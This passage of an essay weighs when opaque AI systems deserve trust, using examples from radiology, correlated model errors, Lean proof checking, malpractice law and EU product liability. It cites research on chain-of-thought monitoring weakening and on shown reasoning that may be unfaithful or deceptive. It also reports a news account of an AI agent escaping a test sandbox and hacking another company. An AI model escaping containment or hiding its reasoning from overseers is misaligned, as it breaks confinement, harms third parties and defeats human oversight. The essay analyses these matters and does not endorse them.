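This reason is getting weaker. The UK's AI Security Institute tests new models for the government, including how well people can oversee them. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports that, without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes.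 The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

The trend will probably continue. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that models get better at reasoning without written steps as basic training improves their text prediction. Some later training also gives models more control over their written reasoning.

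Diagnosis differs from mathematics, and a model might still need written steps for it. But if a model can reach a diagnosis without them, the steps it shows may not have contributed to the result. A patient would then have even less reason to believe a model's statement that it allowed for his scar. A doctor who only wants to know whether the treatment fits the guidelines can still look up the guidelines.

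### How explanations affect the people who read them

An explanation can also change how readily people accept the verdict. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, by Oliver Lack and colleagues, argues that showing users a model's reasoning encourages them to defer to the model for bad reasons. The steps look like human thought, so users treat the model as something that could make a judgment for them. If they also believe that machines are cleverer than they are, they have a motive to let the model judge for them.

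Lack and colleagues describe several experiments, all run by other researchers. In one, many participants failed to notice that the explanations they were shown prioritized opposite features. When an explanation contradicted known medical facts, some participants said "the model must know something I don't". Other research suggests that an explanation can make people trust an AI system even when the explanation's content is random.

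More faithful explanations might not solve this. If a system mistakes a scar for cancer because of the scar's ragged edges, and accurately reports that reason, the explanation gives a patient who can't tell scars from tumours no more reason to doubt the diagnosis. Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be discouraged from asking models to give users reasons at all.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, argues that explanations that only approximate what an opaque system did can still improve users' working knowledge of the system, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. Suppose a rough heat map suggests that a system responded to a metal marker at the edge of the scan. The map may be wrong about the details, but it gives the radiologist a good reason to look again before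 she accepts the system's conclusion.

Both sides have a point, because the radiologist knows that a metal marker isn't a sign of cancer, while a patient might not. The skin cancer experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that, for lay people, much depends on how often the system is right.

A ban on reasons would also have a drawback, since the patient would lose the chance to notice that the system's data wrongly listed him as a smoker. A hospital could keep most of this benefit by showing patients a list of the facts the system received about them, without any argument for the diagnosis. Patients could then correct mistakes, and the list would probably do less than an argument to persuade them that the diagnosis was right.

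### Asking again with one fact changed

In an article for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater and Simon Myers argue that we get along even though people invent reasons, because we don't just accept the reasons they give. We challenge those reasons, ask people what would change their minds and notice when they contradict themselves. Chater and Myers think we should question AI systems in the same way for as long as we use them, though they warn that a system could pass all these checks and still be unreliable or deceptive.

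The patient with the scar could do this by comparing a language model's answers when he mentions his surgery and when he leaves it out, rather than asking the model whether it allowed for the surgery. Researchers can check how a pneumonia model treats asthma in the same way. This is easier with a machine than with the radiologist, who remembers her first answer and may not want to change it.

The comparison is useful only if the model doesn't defer too easily to the user. A model that accepts a wrong answer because someone tells it to might also drop a correct diagnosis because the patient says the patch is just a scar. He should therefore mention the surgery without saying what he thinks it means. He could also mention a fact that shouldn't matter, such as an old knee operation. A good radiologist would tell him that the knee is irrelevant. If the model changed its diagnosis because of the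 knee, he would have a good reason not to rely on it.

So experts are no longer the only sources that can answer questions, but a good answer from an expert is still better evidence of competence. A radiologist who handles objections well probably reads scans well too. As with licensing exams, this inference is weaker for AI. It fails completely when a language model is used to explain the verdict of a separate program that sorts scans, because the language model may have no information about why the program gave that verdict, even if it has a lot about cancer. Even when a single model does both jobs, somebody has to test whether models that answer objections well also diagnose well. Without such a test, a patient who can't judge the answers himself should give little weight to how well a model argues and look at how often its diagnoses have been right.

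## What agreement among experts or models proves

A patient who doesn't know how often a model's diagnoses have been right might check one with a doctor or another model, much as scientists check each other's work. Agreement is good evidence only if the checker would probably have disagreed with a wrong answer.

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is right exactly as often as the guru, but someone who asks a thousand followers learns no more than someone who asks the guru. So we can know that every expert in a group has an excellent record without knowing how much evidence their agreement provides.

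### How much a second opinion adds

Suppose a radiologist says that a scan shows cancer. The likelihood ratio of her report is the probability that she would say this if the patient had cancer, divided by the probability that she would say it if the patient didn't. If a colleague agrees with her, the ratio for both reports together is her ratio multiplied by this one:

*probability that the colleague agrees when she is right ÷ probability that the colleague agrees when she is wrong*

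Goldman's result follows. If the colleague is as likely to agree when she is wrong as when she is right, this ratio is 1, and his agreement adds nothing. The guru's followers always agree, but the result also holds for a colleague who agrees 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same whether she is right or wrong.

Take 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have cancer, so the chance is 10% before anyone looks at a scan. The radiologist says "cancer" for 90% of the patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. That is 90 of the 100 with cancer and 90 of the 900 without it, so a patient she flags has a 50% chance of cancer (90 out of 180). The table shows what happens when she asks one of three colleagues about those 180 patients:

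| Colleague | Agrees when she is right (90 patients) | Agrees when she is wrong (90 patients) | Chance of cancer if both say so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionally independent | 81 (90%) | 9 (10%) | 81 ÷ 90 = 90% |
| Shares many of her errors | 85.5 (95%) | 54 (60%) | 85.5 ÷ 139.5 = 61% |
| Equally likely to agree either way | 72 (80%) | 72 (80%) | 72 ÷ 144 = 50% |

Two readers are conditionally independent if, among patients with cancer and among patients without it, an error by one doesn't make an error by the other more likely. Agreement from a conditionally independent colleague raises the chance of cancer from 50% to 90%, but agreement from a colleague who shares many of the first reader's errors raises it only to 61%.

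The colleague who shares the radiologist's errors could be just as accurate as the independent one. He could catch, on average, 4.5 of the 10 cancers she missed, raise 36 false alarms among the 810 healthy patients she cleared, and still be correct for 90% of patients with cancer and 90% of healthy patients. A hospital that tested the colleagues separately would find them equally accurate. The independent colleague disagrees with her on half of the patients she flags, and the other on fewer than a quarter. If the hospital preferred the one who agreed with her more often, it would choose the worse check.

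Goldman describes two ways a second expert can be at least partly independent. The expert can reach a conclusion by a separate route, such as a separate experiment, or can listen to a colleague's reasons, look for objections the colleague never considered, and agree only if those objections fail. The philosopher John Pollock suggested that we may assume experts are independent unless we have evidence otherwise. Goldman rejects this because people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third parties. So a small group of experts who think independently can be better evidence than a large group who don't.

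### Two readers for one mammogram

In breast cancer screening, two radiologists often read each mammogram. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms for which neither reader saw the other's decision. The first readers called back 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers called back another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. So the second readers found about 12% of the cancers that screening detected, but also added 530 false alarms.

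Those second readers were not like the guru's followers. But the figures include only cancers that at least one reader noticed. If both overlook the same faint mass, nobody calls the woman back, and the mistake is discovered only if she is diagnosed later. The total may also overstate the benefit of a second reader. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* reports that the cancers only the second reader found in the English screening programme were smaller and of lower grade, and that some may never have caused harm.

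Second readers don't always work blind. In the Dutch screening described in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, they tried to decide before looking at the first reader's opinion, but nothing fully prevented them from seeing it, and the researchers thought it might have influenced them. European guidelines used to recommend blinding, but a later version dropped the recommendation except for research. Blinding can keep a reader from simply going along with a colleague's verdict, but it also keeps the reader from looking for flaws in the colleague's reasons, which is Goldman's other route to independence.

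In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists could see the areas the AI system had marked, so the trial doesn't show that they checked the system independently.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models give the same wrong answer. They used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions:

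| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same answer when both models are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |

Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Random guessing is a weak baseline for comparison. People who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong answers tempting, so human students would also choose the same wrong answers more often than chance predicts. Kim and colleagues show that models are far from independent, but not that they are less independent than people.

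*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares how closely forecasting errors correlate among AI models and among people. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. The figure for human forecasters is usually between 0.1 and 0.3, but it comes from earlier research on other questions. Some sets of questions have more outcomes that surprise every forecaster, which raises the correlation. The gap is large enough that this probably doesn't explain all of it, but GPT-4o is also an old model now.

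If *n* sources have an average error correlation of *r*, they count as about *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent sources. Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 count as 3 ÷ 2.54, or about 1.2, independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.2, in the middle of the human range, they count as about 2.1.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this formula to language models that judge which of two answers is better. Their main group of ten judges, made up of five small models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. They also tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. These models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges.

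The best models may share errors because they get only the hardest questions wrong. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, measured by how the small models did, and the correlation among the leading models' errors hardly changed. But a question can be hard for a strong model without being especially hard for a weak one. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the correlation. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong and all three judges got those questions right, more than a third of their apparent errors would be errors in the key.

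The formula describes how precisely a group's average error rate can be known, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. Independence can't always make up for inaccuracy. When they combined six leading models with five small ones, the group was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

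Collecting more answers doesn't help much either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when different models made rough numerical estimates, their errors had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 answers were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Repeated answers from a single model had a correlation of 0.91, so 30 were worth about 1.1. If a patient asks the same chatbot the same question 30 times, the answers mainly show how consistent the chatbot is.

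Choosing models for their differences seems to help. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups selected for diversity gave fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but they gave 1.2 fewer right ones and left 5.5 more unanswered. This could be a good trade for a patient, who has more reason to see a doctor when the models can't agree than when they agree on a wrong diagnosis.

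### When a doctor and an AI system disagree

Ross wants to use opaque AI in much the way we use a community of experts. Laypeople can reasonably accept what a large majority of independent experts believe. Ross therefore suggests developing several opaque models with different designs and training data, and checking whether they reach the same decision. People would still make the value judgments, weigh costs against benefits and watch for biased results.

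When Ross wrote this, it was unclear whether enough different models existed. There are now plenty, but the evidence on shared errors shows that models from different companies and with different designs aren't necessarily independent. Ross's proposal therefore also requires testing the models on cases with known answers and measuring how often they are wrong together. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, defends Ross's general method of reasoning about AI systems as if they were human experts. That method works only where the two are alike in the ways that matter to the conclusion, and those likenesses have to be tested, including whether models are as independent of one another as human experts are.

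A hospital diagnosis is more likely to involve one doctor and one AI system. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, ask what should happen when the two disagree. Two doctors can exchange reasons until one convinces the other or they decide to order more tests, but a doctor can't do this with an opaque system. She can neither confirm its diagnosis nor explain why it is wrong, yet she is responsible for whatever she decides.

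Kempt and Nagel compare this to a doctor consulting a colleague who gives a different diagnosis and then dies before explaining it. They think we wouldn't allow the doctor to simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, however good his record was. This seems too strict as a claim about evidence. If the colleague was right much more often than she is, his diagnosis should still change what she believes, even though he can no longer share responsibility for the decision.

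One proposed solution is the "rule of disagreement". If the AI system's output matches the doctor's judgment, she can go ahead. If the two conflict, she must ask another doctor. This would save a lot of work, because doctors would give second opinions only in disputed cases.

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs justifying too, since a doctor and a system may reach the same diagnosis for different reasons or by coincidence. They argue that the rule should therefore require another doctor's opinion in every case, and the AI would then save no time. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, add the danger of "false confirmation", in which the doctor and the system are both wrong and their agreement makes the doctor more confident.

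This problem is more serious the more errors the expert and the system share. The radiologist in the example misses 10 of the 100 cancers. A conditionally independent system that also misses 10% of cancers would miss one of those ten, and the rule would send the other nine patients to another doctor. A system that shares more of her blind spots might miss six of the ten. Both would then clear those six patients, so the rule would not send them to another doctor.

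A hospital could send a random sample of the cases on which a doctor and an AI system agree to a second doctor, ideally one who knows neither verdict. This would keep most of the savings and let the hospital estimate how many errors the first doctor and the system share, although it would miss errors that the second doctor also makes.

The rule also depends on the doctor reaching her own diagnosis first. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that a doctor who saw the system's diagnosis first could adjust her own to match. They suggest a system that responds only to a diagnosis she has already made.

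Pozzi and colleagues think that not every disagreement should be resolved by deciding whom to believe. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor would rather monitor the patient without treatment. Waiting for another doctor could be dangerous, and that doctor might recommend a third option. The system has compared the patient with many similar ones, but the doctor has seen how stable he is and heard his worries about bleeding. She might reasonably settle on a short course of treatment.

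This is a good objection to applying the rule automatically, but it fits treatment better than diagnosis. A doctor can choose a treatment that falls between two recommendations, but a patch on a scan is either cancer or not. The example also shows why a doctor and an AI system can be useful checks on each other, since they are less likely to make the same mistake if they rely on different evidence.

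### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a check can be so good that nobody needs to understand the reasoning it checks. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Someone first writes the theorem and its definitions in Lean, and then a person or an AI system writes the proof. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, tests whether every step follows by fixed rules from Lean's axioms and from results it has already checked. It rejects the proof if any step fails.

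In Goldman's terms, Lean is an excellent second opinion because it almost never accepts a wrong proof. Suppose nine in ten of an AI system's proofs were wrong, and Lean accepted every correct proof and one in a million of the wrong ones. A proof that Lean accepted would be more than 99.99% likely to be correct. Lean's kernel didn't learn from the same data as the AI system, so there is no reason to expect it to make the same mistakes, and a fluent explanation doesn't affect whether it accepts a proof.

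In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model. About 45% of them came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Readers had to judge the remaining 400 or so in other ways. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after the release because of a sign error, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026).

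A wrong sign is easy for a tired reader to miss, but Lean would reject any proof in which it made a step invalid. If the wrong sign were in the theorem itself, however, Lean could accept a perfectly good proof of the wrong theorem. There are several things it doesn't check:

- **Whether the theorem says what people think it says.** In Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 2 − 3 equals 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. A theorem about differences can therefore mean something its reader didn't intend.
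- **Whether the definitions describe anything.** A statement about all objects with a certain property is automatically true if no such object exists.
- **Whether the written paper matches the code.** The paper could claim more than the theorem that Lean checked.
- **Whether the mathematics fits the world.** A correct proof about the equations for air flowing over a wing doesn't show that those equations describe real air.

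People still have to check the theorem and its definitions, but these are usually much shorter than the proof. A mathematician who understands the theorem can rely on an opaque system's proof even if nobody has followed it. Mathematics supports the argument from precedent more strongly than any other field does, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on whether anyone understands the system that wrote it.

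Most medical decisions have no equivalent of a proof checker like Lean. No axioms imply that a pale patch on a scan is cancer. Two patients can have nearly identical scans when only one has cancer, so even perfect reasoning from a scan could lead to the wrong diagnosis. The closest thing to Lean is a biopsy, because the pathologist examines the tissue itself and is unlikely to repeat a mistake about the image. But pathologists make mistakes too, a biopsy can harm the patient, and it doesn't settle whether treatment is worthwhile. Computers can check narrower matters, such as whether a doctor calculated a dose correctly from the patient's weight, if the recorded weight is right.

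A program could check whether a statute that an AI system cites exists. This would be useful because many citations are wrong. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* that only about half of the legal provisions cited by 15 models were correct. The rest were the wrong provision or didn't exist. But a real provision may not apply to the case, and deciding whether it does may require deciding what a witness saw or what counts as "reasonable" care.

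Even the answers that Manrique and colleagues used to grade the models depended on expert judgment. Their reviewers edited 93% of the questions at least once before approving them, and in most areas of law only one specialist evaluated each question. The researchers didn't measure how often specialists working separately would have agreed, so it is hard to know how many of the models' errors another competent lawyer would have counted as errors.

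## What professional accountability adds

A judge can fine a lawyer who cites a nonexistent statute, and a patient can sue a radiologist who misses an obvious cancer, but nobody can fine or sue a language model. Critics of the argument from precedent often emphasize this difference. However, accountability may do four different things, and not all of them bear on whether the radiologist is right.

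| What accountability may do | How it applies to the radiologist | Does it give the patient a reason to believe her? |
|---|---|---|
| Give a motive for care | She looks harder because a mistake could cost her | Yes, if doctors with more to lose make fewer mistakes |
| Remove bad practitioners | A board stops dangerous colleagues from practising | Yes, if the doctors who remain are better |
| Compensate the injured | Her insurer pays a patient whose cancer she missed | Hardly, but a mistake costs him less |
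| Provide someone who owes an answer | She has to explain the mistake to him | Hardly, but he is entitled to an explanation |

A patient who will get $500,000 if his radiologist is wrong may be readier to act on the diagnosis, but the diagnosis is no more likely to be correct than if he were to get nothing. A developer's voluntary promise to pay for errors, however, can be evidence that its system is accurate. Suppose a developer charges $20 a scan and offers $200,000 for every cancer its system misses. If 30 in every 10,000 women screened have cancer, the developer loses money once the system misses more than one of the 30. A developer that makes this offer and can afford to honour it presumably expects very few misses.

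The explanation a doctor owes after a mistake matters because she may have wronged the patient, and money doesn't make up for that. Some philosophers think we can trust only people, because only people can take responsibility for such wrongs. But a duty to explain mistakes makes the doctor's diagnosis more likely to be right only if it makes her more careful beforehand.

### How often negligence leads to a claim

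In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, researchers reviewed about 30,000 records of patients who stayed in New York hospitals in 1984. *Incidence of adverse events and negligence in hospitalized patients* reports that medical care injured patients in 3.7% of stays and that 27.6% of those injuries were due to negligence, or about one negligent injury in every 100 stays. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991), in *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence*, matched the records with malpractice claims. Of 280 patients injured by negligence, eight had filed a claim. Statewide, an estimated 1.5% of such patients filed claims. Most claims in the sample were about events that didn't meet the study's definition of a negligent injury.

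At that rate, a doctor who had negligently injured ten patients would have about an 86% chance of facing no claims from them. So a patient learns very little from the fact that nobody has sued his doctor.

The system does better with the claims it receives. For *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006), doctors reviewed 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. Patients received money in 73% of the claims where the reviewers found that an error had caused the injury, and in 28% of those where they found an injury but no error. The share of claims paid rose from 19% to 84% as the evidence of error got stronger. The reviewers could see how each case had ended, which may have influenced them. When two of them judged the same claim about a missed or delayed diagnosis, their agreement was only moderate.

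If both studies' rates applied to the same population, about one negligent injury in 90 would lead to payment (1.53% × 73%). This estimate is rough because the studies covered different places and years, and "error" is a broader category than negligence. The average claim closed five years after the injury, and for every dollar of compensation, another 54 cents went to lawyers, experts and other administrative costs.

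### Whether the threat makes doctors more careful

Fear of a lawsuit could improve care even if lawsuits seldom follow negligence. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reports that about 31% of American doctors have been sued for malpractice. Insurance usually covers the award, but not the stress, the lost time or the damage to a doctor's reputation.

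There is little evidence that this fear improves care. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no association between liability risk and the quality or results of care. An accompanying editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), objected that the review may have hidden real effects by combining subtle legal changes with other measures of risk, such as insurance premiums. The editorial added that doctors tend to have an incomplete understanding of the law and don't respond much to actual differences in their risk.

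Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 findings on laws that make it harder to sue or limit what patients can win. Caps on payments for pain and suffering generally reduced the risk of claims without making patients' outcomes worse. There were exceptions, including one study that found more deaths from medical and surgical complications after states introduced caps. A hospital association, whose members have an interest in the conclusion, funded the review. Courtemanche and Garuccio also warn that a study may find no effect because its estimates are too imprecise to detect one.

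Active-duty patients treated on American military bases can't sue their doctors. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found that doctors ordered fewer diagnostic procedures for these patients. In a separate study of births, they found no evidence that immunity from lawsuits affected the health outcomes they measured.

These doctors still answered to colleagues, superiors and their own consciences, so the research can't show that accountability in general is useless. But it gives patients little reason to believe a radiologist just because they could sue her. What the law requires of doctors may matter more than how much they could lose. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, found signs that treatment improved when states held doctors to higher clinical standards. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that the improvement appeared in areas where care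 had been poor, with no detectable change elsewhere.

A patient can't assume that a doctor with a bad record would have lost her job by now. In a 2019 study, David Studdert and colleagues followed about 480,000 American doctors. Just over 2% of them had two or more paid malpractice claims, and these doctors accounted for 39% of all paid claims. Doctors with many claims were more likely to stop practising than doctors with none, but more than 90% of those with at least five kept practising. Some of them may have been good doctors in risky specialties.

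### When having to justify a judgment improves it

Psychologists have studied a milder form of accountability, in which people expect to justify their judgments to someone. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999 and found that accountability often didn't improve judgment and sometimes made it worse. People who knew their audience's views tended to agree with them. People who made a decision and only then learned they would have to explain it tended to defend it.

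Accountability was most likely to make people think hard and self-critically when they knew before forming an opinion that they would have to justify it. It also helped if they didn't know the views of the people they would answer to, and if those people were well informed, had a legitimate reason to ask, and cared about accuracy and how the judgment was reached.

Thinking harder didn't always help, either. In one experiment, people predicted students' grades from useful facts, such as hours of study, mixed with irrelevant personal details. The irrelevant details had more influence on those who expected to have to justify their predictions.

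Early experiments suggested that people judge better when they must answer for how they reached a decision than when they must answer for its results. Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) later randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to answer for their process, their results, both or neither. But in this study, the forecasters who answered for results were more accurate than those who answered for process, and the gap grew over time. Answering for process did, however, lead forecasters to share more useful knowledge with other people.

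Forecasters in a tournament regularly learn whether they were right, but a radiologist may never learn what happened to a patient she cleared. Holding her accountable for results would work only if someone followed up with those patients and told her the outcomes.

If these findings carry over to medicine, a malpractice suit is a poor way to improve a doctor's judgment, because it usually comes long after the decision and gives her a strong reason to defend it. It would be much better if a radiologist knew in advance that colleagues would check a sample of her scans against biopsies and later diagnoses. A patient has more reason to believe a radiologist who works under such checks than one he could only sue.

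### Who answers for an AI system's mistakes

An AI system has no career or licence to lose, but a program that only sorts scans doesn't need a motive to be careful, because it doesn't get bored or hurry to finish a shift. The developer and the hospital do need a motive, and the risk of being sued by patients gives them one. The developer can also correct an error in every copy of the program, but only if somebody finds and records it, and a company may prefer not to look for errors.

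In American law, a patient who sues a doctor has to show that she had a duty to treat him, that she fell short of professional standards, and that this caused him an injury the courts can compensate. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked out in 2019 what this probably means for a doctor who uses AI. The table covers four cases in which a patient comes to harm:

| What the AI system recommended | What the doctor did | Is she likely to be liable? |
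|---|---|---|
| Standard treatment, wrong for this patient | Followed it | No |
| Standard treatment, right for this patient | Overrode it | Yes |
| Unusual treatment, wrong for this patient | Followed it | Yes |
| Unusual treatment, right for this patient | Overrode it | No |

The doctor is legally safest if she gives the standard treatment, whatever the system recommends. This protects patients from bizarre advice, but it also discourages her from following the system when it recommends something better. That could change if following AI becomes part of the professional standard. Even then, a doctor who overrode a system that is more accurate on average would not automatically be negligent, because negligence depends on what a reasonable doctor could have understood and done in the circumstances.

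Jurors may be less forgiving of a radiologist who misses something an AI system found. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) described an imaginary lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. 50% of participants sided with the patient when an AI system had also missed the bleeding, compared with about 73% when the system had found it. A radiologist who expects this knows that agreeing with the system will be easier to defend in court, and Lerner and Tetlock found that people tend to conform when they know which answer will be easier to defend.

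A hospital may have to pay for its employees' negligence, or for its own carelessness in choosing or maintaining an AI system. The developer's liability is less clear. A product's maker can be liable for defects without having been negligent, but American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), classifies software as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The old rules still cover anything a company sold before then.

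Suppose a system misses a patient's cancer because it tends to overlook faint patches in images from older scanners. Under the new rules, the patient doesn't have to show that the developer was careless. He does have to prove that the system was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it, and the directive helps him in several ways:

- **Evidence.** If his claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results for older scanners. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the system was defective.
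- **Complexity.** If technical complexity still makes his case excessively hard to prove, he need only show that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely. The court must then presume it, though the developer can try to rebut the presumption. DataGuidance notes that he doesn't have to explain the AI system's specific characteristics to show that he faces this difficulty.
- **Other people's mistakes.** The developer owes him no less because a doctor also made a mistake.

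The directive therefore doesn't require anyone to explain how an opaque system produced its output. It puts the burden of that opacity more on the developer than on the patient. This fits the view that institutions can make up for some of what a machine lacks, although a right to compensation doesn't show that the system is accurate.

The patient could also lose. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a system whose maker discloses that it misses one cancer in ten may be performing as promised. Under the directive, courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage has failed to do so, but they will have to decide whether an ordinary miss counts. In many cases, a developer can also escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence should be hard to use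 for the older scanners, since comparing results would have revealed the problem without any understanding of the network.

Countries must also write the directive into their own law by December 9, 2026. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not introduced a bill in parliament, as Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

The European Commission proposed separate rules on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do, while a leading centre-right member says the EU's existing AI Act is enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The debate also covers harm that systems cause during testing, before anyone sells them (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). The new directive leaves a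 gap here, since a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves it never put the product on the market or into service.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A California lawsuit concerns harm of this kind. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it had misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards. Bonta calls the company a "public nuisance" under state law and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened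 its safeguards and published detailed reports.

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI's poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable." To prove this, the state would need to show what OpenAI knew about its models and what precautions it took, but not why the agent acted as it did. The court hasn't ruled yet, but if it accepts this approach, a company could not avoid responsibility just by saying that nobody understands its system.

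At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, partly over dangerous medical advice from ChatGPT. Those cases are closer to the patient's situation because they concern people who relied on a system's output.

### Answering for someone else's judgment

Legal responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications* (Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven, 2025) describes how a doctor can end up morally bound to follow a system she can't assess.

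Imagine that a system warns that a premature baby is developing sepsis. The doctor sees no sign of it, but the system is usually more accurate than she is, and she can't check this warning before she has to act. If she ignores it and the baby dies, she won't be able to justify the risk. So she seems obliged to give antibiotics, and then to answer for a judgment that wasn't hers. Pozzi and colleagues call this harmful epistemic dependence. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

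One reply is that doctors already act on results they can't check. A doctor who trusts a blood test is accountable for ordering the right test, making sure the sample came from the right patient, and judging whether the result fits what else she knows, but not for the test's chemistry. She can make similar judgments about an AI system.

A stronger reply is that being unable to check a warning doesn't by itself oblige the doctor to follow it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 babies have sepsis. The system detects 90 of them and raises 90 false alarms among the other 900. The doctor goes by different signs, and her errors are unrelated to the system's. She detects 80% of the babies with sepsis and wrongly suspects it in 20% of the rest. The system is better on both counts. But she disagrees with 90 of its warnings, and only 18 of those babies, or 20%, have sepsis.

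A 20% chance of a deadly infection easily justifies antibiotics, but it would not justify a treatment nearly as dangerous as the disease. Either way, the doctor can give the parents reasons for her decision without knowing how the system works, and she can take responsibility for those reasons.

She can do this only if the hospital has measured how often each of them is right when they disagree, and if she forms her own opinion before she sees the warning. This fits what Pozzi and colleagues propose, since they think better workplace design could address the problem.

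The reply doesn't help a doctor who has no evidence of her own. Suppose a hospital expects her to sign several hundred AI reports a night and gives her no time to open the scans. Her signature doesn't make the reports any more accurate, and blaming her for a missed cancer would mostly protect the people who set her workload. If the hospital has good evidence that the system is safe without a doctor's review, it should take responsibility for the results. Otherwise it should give her time to look at the scans.

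## Whether the precedent covers decisions imposed on people

A patient who doubts a hospital's AI reports can ask for another reading, go to a different hospital or refuse treatment. A defendant has none of these options if a judge keeps him in jail before trial because a program scored him as likely to miss his court date. Critics of the argument from precedent can therefore accept that patients are justified in relying on opaque AI, but deny that officials are justified in using it on people who have no choice.

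### From believing to imposing

The argument's conclusion about "accepting" AI decisions covers both the patient, who believes a diagnosis, and the defendant, who only has to put up with a ruling. The judge relies on the program, but the defendant suffers if it is wrong.

Suppose the program has a good record, and 30% of the defendants it labels high-risk miss court when judges release them. A judge can reasonably believe that a defendant with this label has about a 30% chance of missing court. But if judges jail 100 such people, they lock up about 70 who would have turned up. Testing the program's accuracy can't settle whether that is acceptable. This would still be true if everyone could follow the program's reasoning, so opacity doesn't cause this part of the problem.

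Opacity matters because a defendant needs to know the case against him in order to answer it. Suppose a friend who has never been wrong about such things tells the judge over dinner that the defendant plans to flee. It may be rational for the judge to believe her, but it would be wrong to jail the defendant on her word without giving him a chance to reply.

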